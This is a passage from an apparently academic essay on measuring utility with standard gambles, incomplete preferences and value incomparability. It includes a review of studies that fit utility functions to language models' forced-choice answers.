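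Many people find the task hard. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* mentions an earlier study in which researchers judged a postal version unworkable because many patients did not understand it. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* avoided the ping-pong method because of similar reports, and its website blocked illogical answers, such as accepting a gamble at one chance of full health but refusing it at a higher chance. Blocking these answers catches slips, but the data then cannot show whether anyone really has such preferences.

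This kind of search produces a number even if the respondent has no indifference probability. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes the point of indifference as one where the respondent "cannot unequivocally decide". That description fits both someone who thinks the two options are equally good and someone who cannot compare them, and the interviewer records the same p for both.

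Researchers sometimes have to combine answers from several gambles to calculate one utility. In *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state*, respondents compared five health states with gambles between perfect health and a very bad state called the "pits", and then compared the pits with death. Suppose the pits has a utility of 0.2, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, and someone is indifferent between another state and a 60% chance of perfect health (otherwise the pits). That state's utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. An error in the utility of the pits therefore affects the utilities of all five states.

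Respondents who thought the pits worse than death chose between death for certain and a gamble on perfect health or the pits. If someone is indifferent at an 80% chance of perfect health, expected utility theory gives the pits a utility u such that 0.8 + 0.2u = 0, which makes u equal to −4. That study's convention was to record −0.8 instead, so that no state could score below −1. This keeps a few extreme answers from dominating an average, but −0.8 is not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

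### Risks, years and ratings

Researchers also use two alternatives to the standard gamble. In a *time trade-off*, the respondent gives up years of life instead of accepting a risk. If she is indifferent between ten years with frequent headaches and seven years in full health, the headaches score 0.7. On a *rating scale*, she marks where a state falls between the best and worst states and gives up nothing. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that time trade-offs accounted for 40% of the measurements, rating scales for 31% and standard gambles for 29%.

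Rating scales usually give the lowest scores. In *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, these scores were lower than the standard gamble scores in every scenario. The study suggests that respondents disliked risk and overestimated small chances of a bad result. Only the overestimate is clearly a mistake, since an indifference probability is supposed to reflect a dislike of risk.

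Standard gambles also often give higher scores than time trade-offs, although *Vision and Quality of Life* describes the two as similar in magnitude. A gap between them is consistent with coherent preferences, because the time trade-off score equals the utility only if twice as many years in full health are worth twice as much. If the value of a life instead rises with the square root of its length, someone who would exchange ten years with headaches for seven in full health has a time trade-off score of 0.7 but gives the headaches a utility of √0.7, or about 0.84, and should answer 0.84 in a standard gamble. Chappell's holist, who judges a life by what there is time to do in it, has no reason to expect the two scores to match.

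The length of time also matters within each method. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members of the UK public to value three states of osteoarthritis, once lasting ten years and once lasting as long as they expected to live. Thirty-five people did both versions in the first phase and 101 in the second. Utilities tended to be lower over the expected lifetime. Calling this inconsistent would be odd, since ten years with arthritis and the rest of one's life with it are different outcomes.

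Some respondents refuse to give anything up. In a 1998 study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 or over, Joel Tsevat and colleagues used time trade-offs over one year and found that 69% would give up at most one month for excellent health. In a standard gamble, a person who refuses every risk of death gets a score of 1, the same as someone in full health. The smallest risk offered affects how many people get this score. The software with the 100 faces changed the risk in steps of 1%, so a patient who would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 for a cure, but not 1 in 100, got the same score as one who would accept no risk. Others may refuse because they object to staking their lives at all, or to the question.

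Answers also change over time. In George Torrance's 1976 comparison of the three methods, standard gamble answers given a year apart had a correlation of only a little above 0.5. Studies with gaps of a few weeks tend to report correlations closer to 0.8. Some people may have changed their minds over the year, which the theory permits. But even with a correlation of 0.8, individual answers vary a good deal, so the difference between a utility of 0.30 and one of 0.33 doesn't mean much.

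### Asking for the probability or for the sure thing

*Population preference values for treatment outcomes in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia* calls the standard gamble the only technique consistent with the axioms of utility theory. The question comes directly from the theory, but people's answers may not follow it. In 1985, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker tested whether they do by asking the question in both directions.

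With money, an interviewer can fix the sure sum and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for a sure sum, called the *certainty equivalent*. Suppose a subject says that $80 is as good to her as a 50% chance of $200. If she obeys the theory, she should answer 50% when asked later what chance of $200 is as good as $80. Hershey and Schoemaker tested this by using subjects' answers from one session to set the questions in another a week later. For gains, many subjects asked for a higher chance than their other answers implied. Asking for probabilities therefore made them look more averse to risk than asking for sums did.

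One suspected cause is that people give certainty extra weight. This can raise standard gamble scores, but it does not explain Hershey and Schoemaker's result. A subject who treats a 50% chance as if it were 42% will do so in both sessions, so the two distortions cancel out and she should still come back to 50%.

Hershey and Schoemaker favoured an explanation based on losses. When the interviewer fixes the sum at $80, the subject may start to think of it as hers. She then sees the gamble as a chance to gain $120 or lose $80, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains. When she has to name the sum herself, she has no fixed amount to get attached to.

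Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker published a correction in 2001 that covers both causes. Let u be the true utility of the sure outcome, on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0. Winning then gains 1 − u and losing costs u. At the stated probability p, the weighted gain and the weighted loss are equal:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that people give to chances of gains and losses, and λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. Solving for u gives

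u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that λ is typically 2.25. Their figures give an 80% chance of a gain a weight of 0.61 and a 20% chance of a loss a weight of 0.26. With these values, a stated probability of 0.8 corresponds to a utility of only 0.51.

A correction of this size would make the agent's values look much more holistic. Her utilities of 0.3 for C and 0.4 for F are correct only if her answers are free of these biases. If she had the typical biases, the corrected utilities would be about 0.19 and 0.24. The calling and the family on their own would then account for a total of 0.43 of the value of W, and their combination for the other 0.57, up from 0.30.

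The correction uses Tversky and Kahneman's figures, which came from 25 graduate students choosing between money gambles, and there is little reason to expect the same numbers for a calling. It also assumes that she has a true utility that differs from what she says. A realist about utility can accept this, but a formalist, who thinks the numbers only redescribe her choices, needs another reason to overrule one set of choices in favour of another, such as what she would stand by after seeing the conflict.

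Another remedy is to remove the certain option. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville proposed in 1986 that interviewers ask people to compare two gambles. The agent would say what chance of W, otherwise N, is just as good as a 50% chance of C, otherwise N. By independence, her answer should be half of 0.3, or 0.15. Neither option is certain, so she can't favor one for its certainty.

Hershey and Schoemaker's check is much harder to run on her ideals than on money. To find her certainty equivalent, an interviewer would offer her an even chance of W or N and ask her to name a life that would be just as good if she could have it for certain. With money, the interviewer can raise a sum a dollar at a time until it matches the gamble, but there is no such series of lives between C and W. She might imagine a calling with a strained family, or a close family with a half-hearted calling, but on a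 holistic view these are new wholes that she would have to judge from scratch.

### Letting people decline to choose

Every method so far has forced people to give a number. Since 2006, several groups of economists have instead let subjects express doubt or avoid the choice. All five experiments below used money.

In 2007, David Butler and Graham Loomes had people compare bets using four possible answers: a definite or an unsure preference for either option. People gave unsure answers over a range of values rather than at a single point. Butler and Loomes used these ranges to explain *preference reversals*, in which people choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. When subjects gave probabilities instead of prices, the opposite reversal became more common. If many values seem acceptable to someone, the form of the question can influence which one she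 picks.

Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer used a simpler format in 2015. Subjects went down a list of guaranteed sums and marked where they were sure they preferred the lottery, where they were sure they preferred the money, and where they were unsure. Unsure ranges were common and did not go away with practice. But subjects lost no money by ticking "unsure", and a person with complete preferences might tick it because she expects to make mistakes when two options are close.

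In a 2006 study, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let subjects choose between a lottery and a sure sum, or postpone the choice for a small cost. An indifferent person should never pay to postpone, because she would be content with either option now. Many subjects paid, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that these subjects' preferences were incomplete. But someone might also pay for time to work out a preference she already has.

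In a 2019 study, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let subjects choose between two options or leave the choice to a random device. One option had a known chance of winning, which varied from question to question, and the other had an unknown chance. Someone who has complete preferences and always prefers a better chance of winning can be indifferent at no more than one value of the known chance. A substantial share of subjects chose the random device at several values. Indifference cannot explain this, but a preference for randomizing can, because a coin toss between the two options hedges against the unknown chance.

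Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, paid subjects according to preferences estimated from their rankings of gambles, which gave them a reason to report honestly. About 40% said at least once that they could not rank a pair, but they said so infrequently. They did so about as often when the probabilities were objective as when they were not, which suggests that the difficulty came from their tastes rather than their beliefs about the odds. Subjects contradicted themselves more when they had to choose.

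| Experiment | How a subject could hold back | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and Loomes | say that a preference is unsure | expecting to make errors |
| Cubitt and colleagues | mark a range as unsure | expecting to make errors |
| Danan and Ziegelmeyer | pay to postpone | wanting time to think |
| Cettolin and Riedl | let a random device decide | liking to randomise |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | leave a pair unranked | finding the comparison tedious |

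Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a reason to expect contradictory answers when people are forced to choose. A person who must choose between options she cannot compare may choose at random, and so may reverse her choice if offered the same pair again. An observer who assumes her preferences are complete will conclude that she is not fully rational. Some of what health researchers attribute to unreliable answers could have the same cause, though they cannot tell how much from a standard gamble interview.

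Together, the experiments make it hard to maintain that everyone has a sharp indifference probability, even for sums of money. They do not measure how wide the gaps are for lives or friendships. People probably find those no easier to compare than lottery tickets, but this is an inference. The best-known experiments that set money against friendship or life are on taboo trade-offs, and they examine outright refusal, not imprecision.

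### Utilities fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent attempt to measure utilities over things other than money. It studied 23 language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, rather than people. The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", showed a model two at a time, and had it answer only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

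The method does not use indifference probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², so that the chance of a model choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 1 between the means corresponds to choosing x 84% of the time. The size of a gap therefore comes from how consistently the model makes the same choice, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take it from the odds at which an agent would gamble.

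These two scales need not agree, which makes the results for lotteries interesting. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, among the options. They fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems had emerged.

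The choice of outcomes is a problem for holistic values. The entry "a kayak" is not an outcome in the sense the theory needs, because it leaves out the life that the kayak becomes part of. A model could value two of the 500 items far more together than apart, and questions about single items would not reveal this. Such a list would include the agent's calling and family as separate entries, and would omit W unless someone thought to add it.

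A forced choice also cannot record a refusal to rank. Mazeika and colleagues took a model's greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences, but the model could only answer "A" or "B". They noticed that models sometimes chose "A" even when the options were swapped, and argued that this was a way of expressing indifference. Counting such answers as ties made the utilities fit better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered this way when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but reliably chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. These amounts are too far from $3,000 to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options. The test needs much smaller steps, because an indifferent agent would switch to the money for a few extra dollars, while one that could not compare the options might not.

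Some of the preferences disappeared when critics added a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had the same model compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured lives from some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The model may value the lives equally, or training may only have taught it to give a safe answer.

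In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and creativity, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. Models gave one of these two answers in 48% to 100% of cases. "Depends" is a sensible answer for anyone with holistic values, who would want to know the situation before ranking truthfulness against creativity. The models also faced concrete dilemmas in which they had to choose. Their rankings of values in the two settings generally agreed better when they had the extra options for abstract values than when they had to choose in both settings. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the forced answers had mixed firm priorities with arbitrary ones.

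Models also fill gaps in other people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models received preferences that left some bundles of items unranked. They ranked almost all of these bundles anyway, going by the most important item and using the others only to break ties (lexicographic order). Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a discrepancy like Hershey and Schoemaker's. They described a user to six models and asked how much that user would pay for each of several flights, flats and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the user indifferent between two offers. If a user would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, and both cost $100, the price change should be $50. The two kinds of answer disagreed persistently, and no single set of dollar values could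 reproduce both.

Other critics accept forced choice but dispute that the models' preferences are coherent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose an outcome at least as often when it improves, but on average only 59.5% of the sequences showed no drop in how often the outcome was chosen. The test is severe, since one small drop is enough to fail. The models could recognise the improvements, and chose the better of two versions 97% of the time. Their choices were also mostly decisive, which suggests that the drops did not come from a failure to compare the outcomes. Coherence did not clearly increase with model size, as GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4.

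It is also unclear whether fitted utilities measure anything a model pursues. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven models and predicted 94% of held-back choices. They then set the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because work written after a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of comparisons. On the formalist reading, the choices between outcomes are still enough for a utility function, but a realist has little reason to accept the fitted numbers as utilities.

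## When no single probability marks indifference

So far, the agent with the four possible lives has had exact indifference probabilities, but suppose her preferences are less definite. She prefers C, the life with only a calling, to a gamble with a 20% chance of W, the life with a calling and a family, and an 80% chance of N, the life with neither. If the chance of W rises to 50%, she prefers the gamble. For chances in between, she has no preference. She also no longer ranks F, the life with only a family, above or below C, though she still prefers W to both and both to N.

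She can't be indifferent at every probability between 20% and 50%, because transitivity allows at most one indifference probability. She also can't be indifferent at just one point in the range, such as 30%, because she would then prefer a 31% chance of W to C, and she doesn't.

In the dial argument, the range of probabilities at which she prefers C meets the range at which she prefers the gamble because her preferences are complete. Without completeness, one range can end near 20% and the other begin near 50%.

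### The small-improvement argument

A similar test works for any two options. Let C+ be the life C with a slightly better salary, so that she prefers C+ to C. If she were indifferent between C and F, this *sweetening* would make her prefer C+ to F. But if she still has no preference between C+ and F, because a few extra dollars don't help her decide whether a calling is worth more to her than a family, then she was not indifferent between C and F.

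This is the *small-improvement argument*. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, trace it to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the completeness axiom. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a version about value influential in the 1980s. Suppose that a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. A ten-dollar raise would improve the clarinettist's career but would hardly make it better than the lawyer's. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have made the clarinettist's better, so they were not equally good.

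Donald Regan and others have replied that we may be wrong about such cases, because clarinet playing and law are so different that one career could be better without our being able to tell. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this objection simple but powerful, and answers it with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant about the drinks, and you are the authority on how they taste to you. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee might fade before you finished the tea, so Chang offers a second case, in which you look at two dresses side by side.

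She also imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' writings at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, and doesn't merely lack evidence that one is. This example is less convincing, because careful judges could reach the same conclusion if they missed a slight difference.

Chang's other answer to the sceptic does not depend on a judgement about any particular pair. Suppose one career is worse than a very different one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. Chang finds it plausible that no single dollar could take it from worse to better. But if the two careers were exactly equal at some salary, fifty cents less would make the first career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a dollar would be enough to take it from worse to better. There must then be a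 salary at which the first career is neither better than the second, nor worse, nor equal. But this argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which no single grain of sand can turn a few grains into a heap.

The sceptic's reply is weaker against de Sousa's version, which concerns preferences. There may be an undiscovered fact about which career is better. But it is harder to believe that the agent has an exact preference between C and a 30% chance of W if she cannot detect it after long reflection and it makes no difference to what she does.

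### Wholes without a common unit

The agent can easily compare C+ with C because the two lives differ only in salary, which she can count in dollars. No such unit measures the difference between C and F. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes gave an early example of this problem using three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set is larger than the others, the second varies the conditions more carefully, and the third supports a broader generalisation. Keynes denied that there was an answer to the question of which generalisation was most probable. In 1975, the philosopher Hans Kamp described Smith, who is better than Jones at mathematical problems but less quick-witted. Kamp argued that without a rule for weighing these two kinds of cleverness, it is not true that either man is cleverer.

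Gaps like these can arise whenever several things matter, so even someone who adds up separate scores may have them. But her gaps are easier to close, because once she decides how much extra salary makes up for an hour's commute, she has decided it for every job. A holist who decides this for C still has to consider it again for a life with children, where the commute would take an hour from evenings with them. The holist may have to compare each pair of wholes separately, and ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 wholes, which make more than half a million pairs.

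Holistic values are compatible with exact indifference probabilities. The agent originally had one for every life, even though she valued a calling and a family more together than apart. But holism requires care in choosing the sweetening. If she values her calling partly because she does not do it for money, a raise might make it less appealing. Chang likewise notes that a change for the worse in one respect may leave the whole better. C+ therefore has to be a life that the agent prefers to C overall, not just C with something desirable added.

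### Incomparable or on a par

Philosophers have explained such gaps in several ways. The table applies four of these explanations to a case where the agent compares C with a 30% chance of W and prefers neither to the other.

| Explanation | How C compares with a 30% chance of W | Her indifference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | no comparison holds | does not exist |
| Parity (Chang) | comparable, but neither better, worse nor equal | replaced by a band of odds |
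| Vagueness (Broome) | it is indeterminate which is better | a blurred point |
| Ignorance (Regan, Paul) | there is an answer that she does not know | an unknown point |

Raz accepts the judgements in the small-improvement argument and concludes that the two careers are incomparable, so even someone who knew everything could not say how they compare. If he is right, the agent has not overlooked anything when she considers a 30% chance of W and fails to reach an answer.

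Chang accepts the same judgements but denies that incomparability follows. She argues that two things could still be comparable if there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, Mozart is comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

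We could do the same with C by making the calling a little duller at each step, until it is a job the agent can hardly bear. That life is clearly worse than F, so by Chang's reasoning C is comparable with F as well.

This *chaining argument* assumes that a small improvement can stop the agent's life from being worse than F but cannot make the two incomparable. The series starts with a life that is worse than F and ends with one that is not, so some small improvement along the way must end that relation. It is unclear why a small improvement could not also end comparability. Chang needs a reason to think that comparability is more robust. The intuition that small changes don't matter is not such a reason, because it would equally imply that C is worse than F.

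If Chang is right, the agent has no single indifference probability for C, but a band of probabilities from 20% to 50% at which the gamble and C are on a par. This band describes which gambles are on a par with C, not how much C is worth. Suppose the value of C were the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, and two options were on a par whenever their intervals overlapped. If C+ had the interval from 0.21 to 0.51, it would then be on a par with C, even though C+ is better. Chang argues more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that no interval representation of value is compatible with parity.

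Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability matters for choice. On her view, we can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable, so if incomparability were widespread, we would be unable to justify many important decisions. The difference matters less for measuring utility. Whether C and the gamble are on a par or incomparable, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to them.

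### A blurred point

The philosopher and economist John Broome explains hard comparisons by *vagueness*. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and Broome thinks "better than" is vague too. As we raise the chance of W, the gamble goes from worse than C to better than C. For some chances in between, it is indeterminate which is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

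In a 1997 paper, Broome argued that incomparability cannot exist alongside this kind of vagueness. Dorr and colleagues attribute to him a *collapsing principle*: if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose that C is incomparable with every gamble in the middle of the range. The upper edge of this range should be vague, since it would be odd if C were incomparable with a 49% chance of W but definitely worse than a 50% chance. At a vague upper edge, C is not better than the gamble, but it is not determinately false that the gamble is better than C. The principle then implies that the gamble is better, which contradicts the assumption that the case is vague. So the range of incomparability must have sharp edges or not exist, and Broome prefers to say that vagueness covers the whole range.

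Dorr and colleagues agree that such cases are vague but reject this argument for it. They imagine sculptors soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. At some moment, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The collapsing principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier, so some of the crown already belongs to it. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so some of the crown does not belong to it yet. The principle thus implies that some but not all of the crown has become part of the statue, which nobody would accept.

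Dorr and colleagues base their own case for vagueness on how people talk about hard comparisons. We sometimes say that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either, meaning only that he is not definitely one or the other. Someone who says that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equally good may likewise mean that none of the three possible rankings is definitely correct. Dorr and colleagues observe that defenders of incomparability tend to hedge, writing, for instance, that there is "no answer" or that it is "perhaps not clear" which of two things is better.

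Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the small-improvement argument proves too much. If the head of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would then have made either CV the better one. They suggest that we often use "equally good" loosely, for things that are close enough for present purposes. When a speaker starts considering a ten-dollar difference in salary, she switches to a finer standard partway through the argument.

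Chang replies that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases. We can settle by stipulation whether to call a man bald, but if we stipulated that law is a better career than philosophy, the question of how the two compare would still be open. In later work, Chang calls this leftover question a "resolutional remainder" and concedes that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so the case for parity also needs this contrast with borderline cases.

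Dorr and colleagues answer with a long series of careers that alternates between law and music. Each career is slightly better than the one two places before it, but neighbouring careers always seem too different to rank. Anyone who denies that either of two neighbours is better than the other will also be inclined to deny that one is good while the other is not. Yet some careers late in the series are good and some early ones are not, so at least one of these denials about "good" must be false. The puzzle about "good" clearly comes from vagueness, and the puzzle about "better" feels much the same.

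Choosing a career matters more than choosing a word, but this does not show that the comparison has a different structure. "Good" is vague too, and people care deeply whether their lives are good. The vagueness account therefore remains a strong rival to parity. If it is correct, each way of making the agent's preferences precise gives her an exact indifference probability between 20% and 50%, but nothing about her determines which way is right.

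### Lives one cannot know in advance

The gap may also arise because the agent does not know what some of her possible lives would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that people cannot fully understand until they have had them and that may also change what they care about. On Paul's view, an agent who has never had a family cannot imagine F or W well enough to assign them utilities.

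Pettigrew (2018) begins *Choosing for Changing Selves* with his own struggle, lasting over a decade, to decide whether to adopt a child. He now values time with friends highly, but he has seen friends become parents and come to value time with their children more. He discusses a *fine-graining response* to Paul, which treats a person's own utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. Without knowing how much she would value a family life, she can assign a probability to each possible amount, perhaps based on what other parents report, and then average those amounts, weighted by their probabilities.

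Suppose the agent already has a calling, so she knows what C is like, and that N is worth 0 and C is worth 2 on some scale. If a family would suit her, W is worth 10, so C is as good as a 20% chance of W. If a family would suit her less well, W is worth 4, so C is as good as a 50% chance of W. If she considers both equally likely, W is worth 7 on average, and she should be indifferent between C and a 2/7 chance of W, or about 29%.

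The average depends on how she sets her scale, because she does not know how good the best outcome, W, would be. If she had given W the utility 1 in both cases, as the standard method does, C would have been worth 0.2 or 0.5, and the average would have been 0.35. The two calculations disagree because the first keeps the gap between N and C fixed and the second keeps the gap between N and W fixed. To choose between them, she has to decide which gaps would mean the same to the person she might become. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to comparing utilities between different selves.

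Even a common scale does not settle whose values should count. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her given her present values, but if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more and find the work satisfying. Paul objects to the averaging itself, on the grounds that relying on what happened to other people would make the agent's choice inauthentic.

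Ignorance also doesn't explain why sweetening has no effect. If the agent gives each possibility a definite probability, she has an exact indifference probability of 29%, and a slightly better version of C would break the tie. A gap remains only if she also can't settle how likely a family is to suit her. The gap then comes partly from her beliefs, and learning more could narrow it. Her gap between C and F need not be of this kind, since a person who had lived both lives might still have no preference between them.

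### The defence of comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that two things are always comparable if we can assess each of them in the relevant respect. They point out that we routinely make inferences that would otherwise be invalid. For example, we infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. By contrast, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

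They find a deeper problem in a principle they call *Strong Monotonicity*: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose C+ is a good life and C falls just short of being one. Then F cannot be incomparable with both, because if F is good, it is better than C, and if F is not good, it is worse than C+. So the pattern in the small-improvement argument cannot occur at the boundary between good lives and the rest, although the reasons for expecting it look just as strong there as elsewhere.

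Defenders of incomparability could make an exception for this boundary, but they would need separate exceptions for the boundaries of "very good" and "extremely good". They could instead reject the principle and say that it sounds right only because we think of clear cases. Dorr and colleagues reply that it also sounds right as a generalisation, such as "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who is not healthy".

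Olle Risberg and Erik Carlson defend incomparability against these arguments in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024). Chrisoula Andreou takes a different approach, suggesting that if there are any cases of incomparability, they involve at least one option that resists being classified as good, bad or fairly neutral. For example, someone who thinks a deep calling and a family belong together may be unable to say whether a life with the calling but no family is good at all, even before comparing it with anything.

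The linguistic evidence counts against the flat claim that C and F are incomparable. It is much weaker evidence that the agent has an indifference probability, for two reasons. First, comparability concerns which life is better, while completeness concerns what she prefers, and one life could be better without her having any view about which. Second, if the comparison is vague, as Dorr and colleagues think it usually is, comparability does not give her an answer to report to an interviewer.

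Comparability may apply more directly if preferring one thing to another just means liking it more, since Dorr and colleagues extend their principle to verbs such as "like". But they restrict it to things that can be assessed in the relevant respect, so that it doesn't require comparing the height of the Eiffel Tower with that of the square root of two. Completeness also covers lotteries that the agent has never considered, and she may not like these to any degree.

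### Choosing without preferring

A simpler defence of completeness is that people have to choose. If the agent must take either C or a 30% chance of W, her choice is supposed to reveal which she prefers.

Wedgwood distinguishes two ordinary senses of "prefer" that this defence conflates: liking something more and choosing it. A man may like his coffee better with cream but choose it black on his doctor's orders. Some decision theorists use the word in a third sense, for a judgement that one option is more desirable overall. None of the three guarantees the others. Choosing involves forming an intention, and the agent can form an intention to take C without liking it more than the gamble or judging it to be better, perhaps just because she has run out of time.

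Defining preference as choice makes completeness true whenever she has to pick something, but her choices can then violate other axioms. Suppose that on Monday she takes C over a 30% chance of W, and on Tuesday she takes a 29% chance of W over C. If both choices reveal preferences, transitivity implies that she prefers a 29% chance of W to a 30% chance, which is absurd. The problem remains if each choice shows only that she likes the chosen option at least as much as the other, because transitivity then implies that she likes the 29% chance at least as much as the 30% chance, and she doesn't.

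She may have had no preference on either day and had to take something. This is a simpler explanation than the one a defender could offer, that her preferences changed overnight. The only evidence for such a change is the assumption that her choices reveal her preferences. Defining preference by choice also leaves out the many lotteries that nobody will ever offer her, unless we add claims about what she would choose. If she would decide on a whim, there may be no fact about what she would choose.

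Economists may still find it useful to treat her choices as though they came from complete preferences. Wedgwood accepts this as a way of predicting behaviour, but points out that it does not show that she has those preferences or that lacking them would be a mistake.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote their remark that it is "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is "appropriate or even convenient". Von Neumann and Morgenstern also suggested, without working it out, that someone with incomplete preferences might need several utility numbers for each outcome. In 1962, Robert Aumann published the first systematic version of expected utility theory without the completeness axiom. He thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions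 of how people behave, but only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as a standard for how people should behave.

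## Choosing with a set of utility functions

If the agent has no exact indifference probability for C, the life with only a calling, then no single utility function describes her preferences. Most of expected utility theory still applies if she obeys the axioms other than completeness. A set of utility functions can then describe her incomplete preferences exactly. She prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. But the set doesn't always determine what she should choose, and she may prefer a coin toss between two lives to a third life even though she prefers neither of the two to the third.

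### One function that respects her preferences

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) showed that an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a weaker kind of utility function. Whenever she prefers one lottery to another, the function gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility, and whenever she is indifferent, it gives both the same. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because the function also ranks pairs that she does not rank.

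The agent's original utilities, 0.3 for C and 0.4 for F (the life with only a family), are one such function. She prefers C to a gamble with a 20% chance of W (the life with both) and an 80% chance of N (the life with neither), but she prefers the gamble to C when the chance of W is 50%. A utility of 0.3 for C fits both preferences. Utilities of 0.4 for C and 0.3 for F would fit all her preferences equally well, so someone who saw only the original numbers would wrongly conclude that she prefers F to C.

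Aumann's function is still useful for choosing. If she always picks the option with the highest expected utility, she will never pick an option when she prefers another available one. But the function doesn't show when she had no preference and could have picked something else.

### A set that recovers them

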